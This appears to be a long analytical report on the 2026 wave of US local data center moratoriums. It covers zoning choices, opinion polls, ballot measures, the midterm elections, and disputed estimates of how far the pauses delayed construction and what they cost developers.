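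Doug Stepina, the councilor who proposed the pause, was concerned about environmental effects and exaggerated promises of jobs. The city's development code had no provisions for data centers, and a revision under way was due to finish by the fall. Staff expected it to give the city time to write "clear and objective criteria" for future proposals, according to Columbia Gorge News. The city has not yet published a definition of data centers or limits on their location, noise, power, water or height.

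Hood River had no commercial or industrial parcel big enough for a standard data center, which needs about 40 acres, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Councilor Anna Cavaleri voted to have the pause drafted but called it "a solution looking for a problem". Her doubt is reasonable for a large campus, but smaller data centers can fit on much less land, such as the 5.4-acre site in Vernon, California.

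Nearby Klickitat County, Washington, had no specific rules for data centers when a developer asked whether the existing code allowed one at Dallesport. The planning commission decided 7–0, with one abstention, that it did, Columbia Gorge News reported. The decision only interpreted the code, so it didn't change the county's zoning or add any standards for data centers.

If Hood River finishes its code, a large project there could still have to wait for state air or water permits, which Oregon's governor has paused until July 2027.

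### The choices in a data center code

The threshold decides which projects the rules cover. Floor area is easier to check on a building plan than megawatts, but it is a poorer guide to a data center's demands. A draft for Birmingham, Alabama, published by BirminghamWatch (2026), uses both, defining a medium data center as having 10,000 to 200,000 square feet "and/or" a demand of 1 to 30 MW. A 100,000-square-foot building drawing 60 MW would be medium by floor area but too large by power. A code can resolve that conflict by putting a project in the higher of the two categories. Birmingham adopted 20 requirements for hyperscale sites in June (Blevins, 2026, *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*).

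The approval process can also vary with size and location. A draft from DeKalb County, Georgia, would allow small and medium data centers by right in industrial districts but require a special permit in office districts. That gives developers a reason to choose industrial land. Linn County, Iowa, considered going further by creating a zoning district only for data centers, as described in *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026). A developer would then have to get its land rezoned before building.

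Conditional use permits can be detailed. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026), published in April, lists mandatory conditions in nine areas for a single proposal. However, developers can't know in advance exactly what officials will demand. By-right approval with strict written standards is more predictable, but it gives residents no hearing on a particular project.

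Loudoun County, Virginia, switched from by-right approval to a special exception for each project only after developers had built many data centers there. According to the Anchorage Assembly's memo on its ordinance, Loudoun's two-stage process protected the rights of existing facilities. Brawley, who wrote the memo, considered this practical but warned that it leaves some owners with better property rights than others. She cited Loudoun as a reason to write Anchorage's rules before anyone applied.

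Setbacks help a data center meet noise limits because sound fades with distance. A noise limit measured at the property line gives inspectors a fixed place to take readings and protects neighboring land where nobody has built yet. On the hypothetical 80-acre site, moving a loud machine from 200 feet inside the boundary to the center would make it about 13 decibels quieter at the boundary. A code also needs a separate limit for low-pitched sound to cover a low hum.

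Anchorage's draft would require a noise forecast before construction. According to the City of Chandler, Arizona, an ordinance its council approved in 2022 also requires a data center to conduct a noise study at peak operation every year for five years after construction. The ordinance limits the hours for testing backup generators and requires advance notice. Anchorage's draft has no such limits on testing.

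Proof of supply usually comes in letters from utilities. Rush County (2026), in Indiana, asks for letters on water, electricity and fiber-optic service. The letters should cover demand on the busiest day, not just the average.

A removal bond is a financial guarantee that pays for demolition if the owner abandons the building. Anchorage's draft doesn't require one. A county that requires one should update the amount regularly. Demolition that costs $5 million today would cost about $9 million in 20 years if costs rose 3 percent a year.

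### Quick and slow endings

Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day pause in under five weeks, after adopting a new zoning district. Charlotte's 150-day pause could now last 497 days.

The amount of work a government takes on probably explains much of the difference. Mason added a district, and Anchorage added a use to its existing permit system. Hood River tied its data center rules to a revision of its whole development code, so a delay in any other part of the code could delay them too.

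Hillsboro, Oregon, which has 35 data centers, split its rulemaking into phases. The city adopted a 120-day pause on July 27 and planned to settle definitions and permitted locations first, in the fall, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*. The council could extend the pause by six months if it needed more time.

Bommarito advises officials to start drafting the permanent rules by the midpoint of a pause. He calls "we needed more time" "an admission of inaction" rather than a legal finding. His model ordinance has 13 sections, including a work plan, a process for granting waivers and an automatic end date. The template covers the pause, so a county still has to write its own zoning standards. For that stage, the Urban Institute, a research organization, published *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026), a checklist of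 questions to ask, people to consult and tools to consider.

Adopting standards doesn't always end the demand for a pause. Little Rock, Arkansas, set standards for data centers on June 2, and officials later drafted an amendment to add a moratorium, according to the City of Little Rock. There is no record of whether it passed.

### Are strict standards a ban by another name?

The Anchorage Daily News argued in an editorial that the city's "unnecessary restrictions" would "tell the world we're closed for business". *It's not smart*, a reply on the local opinion site Alaska Landmine, listed three of the main rules: no data centers in residential areas, enclosed machinery, and a utility assessment of power capacity before approval. It pointed out that the editorial hadn't said which was unreasonable.

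The reply is convincing about those three rules, because a well-designed project on suitable land can meet them. Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises data center developers, described the ordinance as a clearer path for reviewing projects. But the reply doesn't address the discretionary permit, which a developer could be denied even after spending heavily on studies and meeting every written standard.

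Other standards can work as a ban, depending on the land available. Tulsa's draft would keep large data centers 1,500 feet from homes. On the 80-acre site, that would leave a strip about 370 feet wide, or 16 acres, if homes lined one side, and nothing if they lined two opposite sides. A city can check for this before it votes by mapping which parcels could meet all its rules at once. If none could, the rules amount to a ban, and a developer has a good argument that a court should treat them as one.

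Anchorage's experience can't yet settle the argument, because no large developer had applied before the ordinance and the city still had no hyperscale data center in June. Davis Wright Tremaine considers limited fiber-optic connections a bigger obstacle for Alaska than regulation. The state's largest proposed project, which could need 1 to 3 GW, would burn local natural gas on the North Slope, hundreds of miles from Anchorage.

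In October the planning commission in Sitka, another Alaska city, voted 4–0 to recommend banning data centers in every zone, rejecting a proposal to allow them by conditional use permit, according to Alaska News' *Sitka planners recommend banning data centers in every zone, not by permit* (2026). City leaders wanted to keep data centers out until proper protections were in place, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Planners Vote Down Data Centers for Now* (2026). Sitka's Assembly makes the final decision.

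## Who organised the opposition, and what did it do to elections?

Many of the people who fought data centers in 2026 got involved because of one proposal near their homes. On November 3, voters decided more than 40 local ballot measures about data centers and chose the more restrictive side in all but one. Democrats who had promised to pause construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia the same night. But their party gained ground almost everywhere, so data centers can explain only part of those victories.

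### Neighbors, ranchers and national groups

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. By March 20, a residents' group had filed 1,529 signatures for a referendum, more than the 1,122 it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. One campaigner in Monterey Park first heard about the project there through a social media post.

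Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, helped residents of ten cities and villages campaign for charter amendments restricting large data centers. All ten amendments passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Farmers and ranchers were often most worried about water. In Texas they told Clayton Tucker, the Democratic candidate for state agriculture commissioner, that data centers threatened their dwindling supplies. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural counties also resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

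Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, has called for a halt to new data centers across the country. Regional groups such as Haw River Assembly in North Carolina worked on county rules. Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years by then, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). People worried about AI itself also joined. Seattle's organizers held public discussions about AI for months before campaigning for a pause.

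Data Center Watch tracks these groups and the projects they oppose, but it isn't an activist group itself. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Its briefings cover the political risks of data center projects, and it sells a quarterly report on blocked projects and new opposition groups.

### What the polls found

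In January 2026, a quarter of US adults had heard nothing at all about data centers, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). In March, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent opposed building an AI data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Another poll from about the same time, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, put opposition at only 49 percent. The figure was probably lower because people could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a quarter chose that answer when the center asked again in the summer, whereas almost nobody in Gallup's poll was undecided.

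Heatmap Pro asked the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, 42 percent opposed a data center near their home and 43 percent supported one, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51 percent in February 2026 and 75 percent in August. TechRadar (2026) gives the figures by party. Exit polls in November found similar levels of opposition, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

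| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to a local data center | Split by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | Strongly opposed: 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents, 39% of Republicans |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 69% of Democrats, 53% of independents, 54% of Republicans |
| Heatmap Pro, in NationofChange and TechRadar | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Opponents ahead by 65 points among independents and 43 among Republicans |
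| CBS News exit poll | November 3 | Midterm voters | 76% | 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents, 62% of Republicans |

The gap between the parties was wider in some polls. In a July survey by Politico and Public First, 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

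People object much more to a data center in their own town than to data centers in general. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40–40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

Pauses had broad support in the two states with good polling on the question. VanderHart (2026) reported in August that two-thirds of Oregon voters favored a temporary block on new AI data centers. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

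### Opposing a data center without opposing AI

The Annenberg surveys best distinguish opposition to local data centers from attitudes toward AI. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while views of AI barely moved. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42 percent to 39 percent, a difference within the margin of error, and the share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed the same.

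Heavy AI users were less likely than people who never used AI to expect it to harm the country (29 percent compared with 54 percent). But they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent compared with 64 percent).

When Gallup asked opponents of data centers in April why they opposed them, half mentioned the resources the centers use, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned costs, and fewer mentioned AI.

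Dislike of AI may still have made people more willing to object, since pessimists about AI outnumbered optimists by two to one in the Annenberg survey. But that dislike didn't change, so it can't explain a 12-point rise. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) also describes the opposition as uniquely American so far, and a general fear of AI should have produced similar opposition in other countries.

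### Why did it spread so fast?

Bommarito counted 31 pauses in force in Ohio in April. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the number at about 125 by September. This rapid increase has at least five possible explanations, and no study on record distinguishes between them.

Gallup's March results don't fit well with the idea that rising electricity bills were the main cause of opposition to data centers. Opposition was lowest in the West, at 63 percent, although California had some of the largest rate increases. People who worried about the cost and supply of energy were only 8 points more likely to object than people who didn't, while the gap for worry about the environment was 26 points.

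Electricity bills seem to have mattered more by the fall. In a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters, conducted by TrueDot.ai and paid for by OpenAI, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23 percent. Harm from AI and strain on the grid followed at 15 percent each. The fear of a higher bill may be enough to turn people against a project. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills.

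Secret deals alone can't explain why the backlash came in 2026, because officials were signing nondisclosure agreements long before then. A good test of whether secrecy contributed would compare places where officials signed these agreements with similar places where they didn't, but that is hard where the agreements are as common as they are in Virginia. Distrust of officials does seem to have hardened opinion. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves.

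Copying between neighbors is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for the pauses. GatherGov found that officials in dozens of places cited another jurisdiction's pause in their meetings. Others probably copied without saying so. Data Center Watch lists several governments that acted with no proposal pending, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a pause that lasts through 2031. Copying explains why councils chose the same measure, but not why people across the country told pollsters they had changed their minds.

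Opposition to data centers was widespread long before the fall campaign. Gallup found 71 percent opposed in March, which suggests that national groups and candidates did not create the opposition. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, ABC News reported, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, and those ads may have strengthened it.

In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, says many people now judge data centers from living near one. She also points to anger at the power of big technology companies. Testing whether that anger contributes to the opposition would require polls that track both trust in the companies and views of data centers. Annenberg's steady results on AI are slight evidence against a sudden surge of anger, though the questions were about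 the technology, not the companies.

Several of these explanations probably apply together. Worry about bills, water and secrecy made residents receptive, and councils could then copy a neighbor's ordinance.

### Does outside money drive the protests?

Trump's claim about China is one version of a broader charge that outsiders are behind the protests. National groups do help local ones, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one on ads that mentioned data centers. But ad spending doesn't show that local groups depend on outsiders' money, and proving the charge would require evidence that they do.

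The industry's allies also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, achieved little with its spending. Ruddock reports that its network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and that an affiliate, Build American AI, made a large effort in Ohio.

Across the 47 measures Lundry tracked, about 190,000 of 260,000 votes favored restricting data centers. Paid organizers can help a petition reach the ballot, but they are a weak explanation for that result.

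### Local votes from April to October

Port Washington, Wisconsin, was one of the first places to vote. In early April, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66 percent) to limit the city's use of special tax districts, which use the growth in property taxes from a project to pay for roads, pipes and other costs. The city now needs voters' approval to create a district with a starting value of at least $10 million or costs of more than $10 million.

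Monterey Park voters then approved a ban in June with 88 percent of the vote. Voters favored limits in all six data center votes held in 2026 before November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Augusta Township, Michigan, had also planned a referendum on a data center rezoning, which was probably one of the six because it wasn't among the November measures.

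Some petitions never reached a vote. In March a judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, couldn't force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected a little over half the signatures they needed.

Many votes took place only because opponents were already organized enough to get a question on the ballot, so the places that voted are probably more hostile to data centers than the average town.

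### The measures on November 3

Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures and Lundry counted 47, in ten states. Both found that the restrictive side lost only once. Much of the difference is in Maine, where Lundry lists seven pauses and Ballotpedia lists three. Ohio had 21 measures, far more than any other state. The table shows a selection of the measures. Its vote shares come from Lundry, except Trenton's, which comes from Rogelberg.

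| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Keep four rezonings for data centers | About 80% against |
| Ashville, Ohio | Keep the village's terms with the developer EdgeConneX | About 80% against |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban data centers | 80% in favor |
| Perry, Ohio | Require financial guarantees from large data centers that seek tax breaks | 87% in favor |
| Grove City, Ohio | Require a public vote on very large developments | 55% in favor |
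| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Adopt zoning | 53% in favor |
| Morgan County, Illinois | Restrict data centers | 88% in favor |
| Alhambra, California | Confirm the city's ban | 83% in favor, with ballots still to count |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects | About 75% against |

The side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent of the vote when the ballot mentioned data centers and 64 percent when it didn't. The measures in Harwood and Sprigg Township didn't mention them. Sprigg Township's passed by roughly 40 votes, although zoning was the township's only way to influence a data center planned at an old power plant.

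The ballots give limited support to the *Washington Post*'s argument, reported in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), that voters hadn't rejected data centers and were only "demanding better terms". By Lundry's count, 18 of the 47 measures were bans, though 14 of those applied only above a certain size, usually 25 MW. Seven were pauses, and only Perry's called for financial guarantees. Measures that set up a procedure did worse than outright bans, the opposite of what one would expect from voters looking for a compromise.

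Ten of the votes were advisory and have little legal force. In Wilmington, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the vote undid rezonings for a project that was no longer planned. Rogelberg describes Ashville's vote as blocking a campus already under construction, but Bonatesta describes the rejected document as a summary of terms to guide the village's negotiations. Rejecting those terms wouldn't necessarily stop construction.

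Trenton's ban blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project and casts doubt on the future of a Prologis data center under construction, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). It probably won't affect a smaller Amazon campus already being built nearby.

### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats took the governorships of all three states from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on new permits. Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner there since 1986 and said his pledge to fight data centers had been critical. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

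Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has promised a moratorium on new data centers, according to Mansoor. In the Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Democrats also won their first majority since 1996 on the commission that regulates Georgia Power. That result may matter as much as the governor's race, because the commission has direct power over what households pay for electricity.

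Wisconsin's governor-elect, the Democrat David Crowley, first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winners of governors' races it looked at favored stronger regulation or restrictions of data centers. Twelve supported a ban or moratorium. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry should expect the winners to try to keep those promises, but warned that communities could lose tax revenue.

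### Data centers or a Democratic wave?

By November 5, with some races uncalled, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. A swing that wide must have had causes that extended well beyond the places with data centers. In the NBC News exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living, compared with 56 percent for AI and data centers.

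Even 56 percent may be too high. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent of that half reported any influence. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3 percent named data centers.

Opposition to data centers was also too common among Republicans to divide voters neatly by party. If Ohio's voters shared the views in the Bowling Green poll, 71 percent of them wanted a pause. A five-point win means Brown received roughly 52 percent of the vote, so roughly 19 percent or more of voters wanted a pause but didn't vote for him.

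Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered anyway, because anger about data centers fed anger about prices. It concedes that Democrats who ran ads about data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left less contrast between the parties. Another possibility is that campaigns ran these ads mostly in close races, where a Democrat would have had a smaller margin whatever the ads were about.

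Climate Power, a group with a stake in the answer, said its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). An advantage on an issue helps a party only if some people base their vote on that issue. A better test of the electoral effect would compare the swing in similar districts with and without a disputed project, but no such comparison is on record.

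The local measures are much better evidence of what voters thought about data centers than the candidate races are, since voters could limit construction and still vote for either party. In the candidate races, the issue most clearly affected what the winners promised. It may have decided a few close contests, but there is no good evidence that it decided the governorships.

Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote on data center measures in December. In Ohio, campaigners want to put a constitutional amendment against large data centers on the 2027 ballot. According to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026), the record turnout in November has made that harder because the number of signatures they need depends on how many people voted for governor.

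## Did the pauses slow construction, and what did they cost the companies?

By late 2026, local pauses had delayed only a small share of the data centers that companies were likely to build. Opposition in general, including lawsuits and refused rezonings, had disrupted many more proposals. Most of the capacity due in 2027 was already under construction, but most of what was planned for 2028 wasn't, so new state pauses could have a much larger effect than the local ones did.

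### Two very different counts

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) reports a total of $156 billion for all of 2025.

In the second quarter, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was still more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The fall is surprising because local governments were discussing pauses far more often by summer than in winter. Opposition may not have weakened, though, since a few huge projects can change a quarter's total. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 was $98 billion, according to Data Center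 Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, checked which projects the pauses were likely to delay. In September it estimated that 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in places with local restrictions faced delay, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. By October its estimate was three projects totaling 2.3 GW, or 11 percent of about 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October estimate leaves out the Texas permit freeze.

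Both organizations sell their data. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for one quarterly report, and its owner, 10a Labs, does research for AI and technology companies, according to Exponent (2025). High totals give customers more reason to buy research on political risk. SemiAnalysis sells its database to technology companies, industrial firms and investors, and its reputation depends on its forecasts of rapid growth. Neither publishes its full list of current projects for free, so outsiders can't easily compare the two lists.

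### Why both counts can be right

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as *blocked* if officials denied it a permit or the developer withdrew it because of opposition, and as *delayed* if its schedule has slipped while the developer still seeks approval. It also says that opposition is seldom the only cause. A project can meet either definition even if no pause applied to it and it was not ready to build.

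SemiAnalysis counts only delays that a pause is likely to cause, and it leaves most early proposals out of its forecasts. It estimated Maine's planned capacity at less than 5 MW when the governor vetoed the statewide pause. Yet the governor wanted an exemption for a project in Jay that presumably exceeded the bill's 20 MW threshold. If opponents stopped a project like that, Data Center Watch would count it, but SemiAnalysis's forecast wouldn't change.

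The two organizations also use different units. Two projects on Data Center Watch's earlier list, of 50 MW and 300 MW, would each have cost $10 million per MW. At that price, $130 billion is about 13 GW, which is far more than 2.3 GW but a small share of what developers have proposed. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that requests for large grid connections in the United States exceeded 1,000 GW by June, most of them highly speculative.

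A blocked project may also return somewhere else. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, then announced a similar one in Buckeye three months later. The withdrawn proposal made up most of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch's first report listed as blocked. The new one counted as a separate project.

Some delays end in cancellation. The same report listed a $24.7 billion campus in Prince William County, Virginia, as delayed. In July 2026, one of its developers, QTS, abandoned its plan after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global. No pause contributed to this, because Virginia localities can't adopt one.

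SemiAnalysis found that most pauses don't affect a project's site, permit or timetable. Canton Township's pause did not cover land that a city had annexed, Chatham County's did not cover a project that already had a permit, and Ypsilanti's water pause could end before construction starts.

SemiAnalysis's estimates can't include developers that never applied because a county had adopted a pause. The amount facing delay also rose by about half between September and October, so the low share may not last.

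### The claim that half of 2026's data centers were canceled

Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data firm whose clients include large power companies, predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the global data center capacity due in 2026 wouldn't open by the end of the year. In the spring, several headlines turned this forecast into a claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 had been delayed or canceled.

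Sightline had found at least 16 GW of data center capacity due in 2026, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no sign of it, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. But Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects and expected 2026 to beat 2025's record for new capacity, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

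The firm blamed shortages of power and equipment as well as local opposition. Its analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition", but that smaller and newer developers had the worst delays.

On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. The next day, Semafor summarized the article, writing that nearly half of the year's US projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". In its headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, Tom's Hardware then presented the expected delays and cancellations as having already happened.

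Knuhtsen and colleagues rejected the claim for two main reasons. First, satellite images showed that the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, so Sightline was missing many projects. Second, much of the capacity Sightline expected to be delayed had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus, had promised 300 MW that year, but satellite images showed no sign of construction.

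Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for data centers that large technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for colocation centers. It dismissed the rival estimates as "vibe-coded", or carelessly produced with AI. Sightline uses AI to collect data, but its researchers review the results, and SemiAnalysis offered no evidence that AI had caused the errors.

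The rebuttal is convincing about cancellations, since even Sightline had found very few. The dispute over delays is harder to settle because SemiAnalysis shares most of its evidence only with subscribers, and no full count of the capacity that opened in 2026 is on record.

### National spending kept rising

Spending on data center construction rose more than 32 percent in 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026). Developers started $84.1 billion of projects from January through July 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026). The cost per square foot also rose sharply, so these figures overstate the growth in physical size.

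The one sign of a slowdown came before the April pauses. In February, *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reported the first fall in construction of new US data centers since 2020. The national figures therefore show no sign that the pauses reduced construction, though it might have grown even faster without them.

### What a six-month delay would cost a 100 MW project

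The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much the developer has already spent. Suppose a 100 MW data center costs $1 billion to build, not counting the tenant's chips, and the developer's money could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere. Suppose also that the project goes ahead unchanged after the delay.

| When the delay comes | Spent so far | Cost of waiting six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | $20 million on land, design and deposits | About $0.8 million |
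| Halfway through construction | $500 million | About $20 million |
| After completion, while waiting for power or a final permit | $1 billion | About $39 million |

Most local pauses affect projects at the first stage. Eco TIP West, for example, said when it sued Chatham County that it had spent $11 million. Rising prices could cost such a developer more than the wait. If construction costs rise 5 percent a year, a six-month delay would add about $24 million to the price of a building not yet started. Higher rents might cover some of that.

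A delay late in a project can cost the tenant far more than the developer. If the tenant has bought $3 billion of chips and plans to replace them after five years, six idle months would waste a tenth of their useful life, worth $300 million. The tenant could avoid much of that loss by installing the chips in another data center with room for them, if it has one.

Local opposition can add to a long delay even without a moratorium, as it did for Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe plans for two gas power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They later ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments.

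In April, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the site to get its first power in 2029.

### What the companies changed

Some companies now pay directly for their data centers' power supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Oracle agreed to supply batteries to the Michigan utility DTE, and that Meta agreed to pay for building and running a dedicated power plant through the utility Entergy. These deals address the complaint that other customers will have to pay for new equipment, but not the complaint about market prices.

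Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Google have begun to drop nondisclosure agreements. This could remove one of the residents' main complaints, but only where other developers and state agencies also drop them. They also say that developers are offering credits on household electricity bills, but their example is a project in Australia, so it is weak evidence about the United States.

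Companies also pay for things a community can use. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant and leased it back to the city for $10 a year. Such offers may win over a council, but they don't reduce noise or preserve farmland.

Many developers respond to opposition by moving their projects. Large companies hold land in several places, so they can withdraw a proposal before a public vote and apply in another county. Others return with a smaller design. According to Data Center Watch, DC BLOX withdrew a 195,000-square-foot project near Richmond, Virginia, in 2024, then proposed a 65,000-square-foot one on the same site, farther from homes and on land that didn't need rezoning.

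On-site power can spare a developer the wait for a grid connection, which can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe leading developers as giving up on the grid one by one. Latitude Media, citing Sightline, reported a much smaller shift, with only 3 percent of the data centers due in 2026 designed to rely entirely on their own power. Many of the best-known projects would combine grid and on-site power. On-site generators also need permits and can draw new opposition, as they did in Vineland, New Jersey.

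The pauses probably explain only part of these changes. The long waits for a grid connection would have pushed companies toward paying for power plants or building their own even if no county had adopted a pause.

### The projects planned for 2028

Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 GW of new data centers in 20 leading states in 2027, with about three-quarters of it already under construction, so local pauses could stop little of it. But some investors doubt that companies can build so fast. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed that only about 25 GW would open in 2027, when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW. SemiAnalysis has since raised its worldwide forecast to more than 50 GW. It cites 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction that would supply over 24 GW of that, which is better evidence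 than what Gerstner himself called a "hunch".

For 2028, SemiAnalysis forecasts 62.2 GW of US additions, and companies hadn't started building most of it by November. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much of the 2028 capacity was in states whose next governor might want a pause:

- about 30 GW if the candidate who favored a pause won wherever one was running;
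- 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won each race, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon favored some kind of pause.

These figures are the total capacity planned in those states. A pause would delay less than that, because some projects will already have their permits and others won't need them until after it ends. In Texas, the largest market, the candidate who favored a pause won. Permits are available there again, but perhaps only until she takes office in January.

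UBS estimated that about 30 percent of the data center additions expected in 2028 were at risk of a pause or delay, according to the market newsletter *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026). Morgan Stanley told clients in August that it didn't expect a national moratorium and that the real constraint was the accumulation of local decisions (Fortune, 2026). Morgan Stanley also projected a 38 GW power shortage for US data centers between 2026 and 2028. Some projects that a pause would delay might therefore have had to wait for electricity anyway.

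Companies still plan to spend heavily. Moody's Ratings expects six of the largest, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, to spend about $785 billion on capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

### The fall in share prices after the election

US stocks had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years on November 4, the day after the election, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, according to *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026). An index of large chip companies fell 12.2 percent, its largest one-day drop since March 2020.

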